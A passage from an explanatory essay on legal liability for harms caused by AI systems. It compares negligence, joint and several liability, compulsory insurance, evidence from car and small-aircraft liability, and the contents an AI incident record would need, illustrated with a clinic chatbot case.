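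A negligence rule can still encourage care when courts make some errors. In the worked example, the deployer would prefer to take care even if it could escape liability in up to 80% of the cases where it was careless, as long as courts never punished it for being careful. If courts wrongly required the user's precaution too, the waste would be only $1,000 a year. Larger errors could do more damage. Shavell explains that companies may take too much care when courts misjudge what they did, and may take no more than the sensible level of care when the standard is far too high.

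Hidden evidence is a more serious problem. When a product causes a foreseeable type of harm, Hilbert would have courts presume a defect, as the EU's new directive does in some cases. The company would then have to prove that it took adequate care. This could be unfair to a small deployer that has no test results, so a court might apply the presumption only to matters each company controls.

A company that compensates the victim also has to be able to recover the other companies' shares. The $60,000 liability cap in the hospital example would leave most of the loss with whichever company the patient sued. A legislature that wants joint and several liability to encourage care could bar companies from using standard contract terms to avoid repaying their share. Large companies that negotiate individually could still agree on a different split.

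### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance addresses the weak incentives of companies with few assets. A deployer with $50,000 in assets can ignore most of a $1 million risk, but an insurer that covers the full amount has to take all of it into account. Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's proposal, in which the required coverage would increase with a model's potentially dangerous abilities.

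In the worked example, one policy covering both the developer and the deployer could produce the best result. An insurer that can see both precautions would charge a premium of $100,000 without them and $30,000 with them, before adding its own costs. The two companies would therefore spend $34,000 on the precautions to save $70,000 in premiums. Separate policies would work less well, because each insurer would consider only its own customer's share of the risk.

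Even a joint policy works only if the insurer can observe the precautions taken and has enough money for losses that hit many customers at once. Hilbert points to American nuclear operators, which must pool their insurance, and to the vaccine injury fund, which is paid for by a tax on every dose. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come through settlements that don't determine whether a vaccine caused the injury.

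Such pools pay victims quickly but do less to prevent harm, because a flat tax charges makers of safer and riskier products the same amount per dose. An AI fund could charge more to developers with worse records, but it would then need reliable evidence of whose system caused each harm.

A requirement to buy insurance could end useful projects run by students, charities or small companies. Applying it only to dangerous activities would avoid most of that loss. The requirement suits a developer testing a powerful model's ability to hack much better than it suits a clinic with a booking assistant. Outsiders can't protect themselves against the hacking test, the developer holds nearly all the evidence, and running fewer such tests might itself be a sensible precaution. Negligence with joint and several liability and easier access to evidence suits the clinic better, because several parties can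 each reduce the danger.

### Evidence from roads and small aircraft

No study appears to measure whether liability has made AI safer. The evidence from other industries is mixed. Several American states limited lawsuits between drivers by adopting no-fault insurance, under which each driver's own insurer pays for most injuries. *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) found that these laws were associated with more fatal accidents. David Loughran's 2001 study for the research organisation RAND found no such effect.

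Shavell gives a reason to expect liability to have a weak effect on drivers. Car accidents account for about half of all American tort litigation, but drivers already have strong reasons to be careful, mainly the fear of injury and of criminal charges. A chatbot company's engineers face no comparable physical danger, so liability might matter more to them, though this is an argument by analogy and not a finding.

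Small aircraft are a closer comparison because the maker and the user both affect safety. In 1994 Congress ended most claims against the makers of small planes once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that a plane became less likely to crash after that age. Owners and pilots apparently took more care once they could no longer expect the maker to pay. This fits the prediction that making one party pay for everything weakens the others' reasons to prevent harm. The finding provides little evidence about harm to outsiders, or about whether liability had led makers to design safer planes.

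### What an incident record would need

Better records would make several of these rules more effective without any change in the law. In the worked example, suppose a database raised a careless deployer's chance of being named from 15% to 25%. The deployer would start taking care, and the total yearly cost for each such product would fall by $18,000, from $82,000 to $64,000.

A list of names would not show who could have acted. The next table uses the clinic case to illustrate what investigators would need to write down.

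| What to record | Entry in the clinic case | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Every party and what it controlled | Developer: model; software firm: instructions and filters; clinic: the off switch | Who could have acted |
| What each party knew, and when | The developer's dose tests; the receptionist's odd reply two weeks earlier | Whether inaction was careless |
| Versions and changes | The model version, the standing instructions and any fine-tuning | Whose change mattered |
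| Available precautions and their costs | A medicines filter for $5,000 | Whether prevention was cheap |
| A test of the cause | The patient's question, repeated with and without the filter | Whether the precaution would have worked |
| The source and certainty of each fact | Transcript confirmed; test results alleged | How far to trust the entry |
| Use and outcome | Number of conversations, who paid and what changed | The accident rate and whether anyone fixed the fault |

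*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register of who controls each layer of an AI system, from the computing power to the records of its conduct. An investigator could then trace a failure in one layer to the party that controlled it. Such a register would have brought Railway into the PocketOS record immediately. It works less well when a combination of layers causes the failure, as in the clinic case. The register would then also need to show who was responsible for testing the model and the instructions together.

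No single company could complete such a record. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company can see little of the chain because it has no direct contract with the parties there. Each company would have to report separately under a shared incident number, and an independent party would have to compare the reports.

Companies will resist investigations if every admission can become evidence against them. Aviation law in the United States partly solves this problem. It keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the probable cause of an accident out of civil trials for damages, but allows the factual evidence its investigators gather. The same rule could apply to a body that investigates harm caused by AI. Victims would still get the transcripts and test results, and engineers could discuss what went wrong knowing that claimants couldn't use the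 investigators' conclusions in court.

Full investigations are also expensive. At $50,000 each, investigating 1,800 incidents would cost $90 million, while investigating only the 50 most serious in a year would cost $2.5 million. Investigators could add a small random sample of the rest, since they would otherwise mostly examine incidents that journalists had already noticed.
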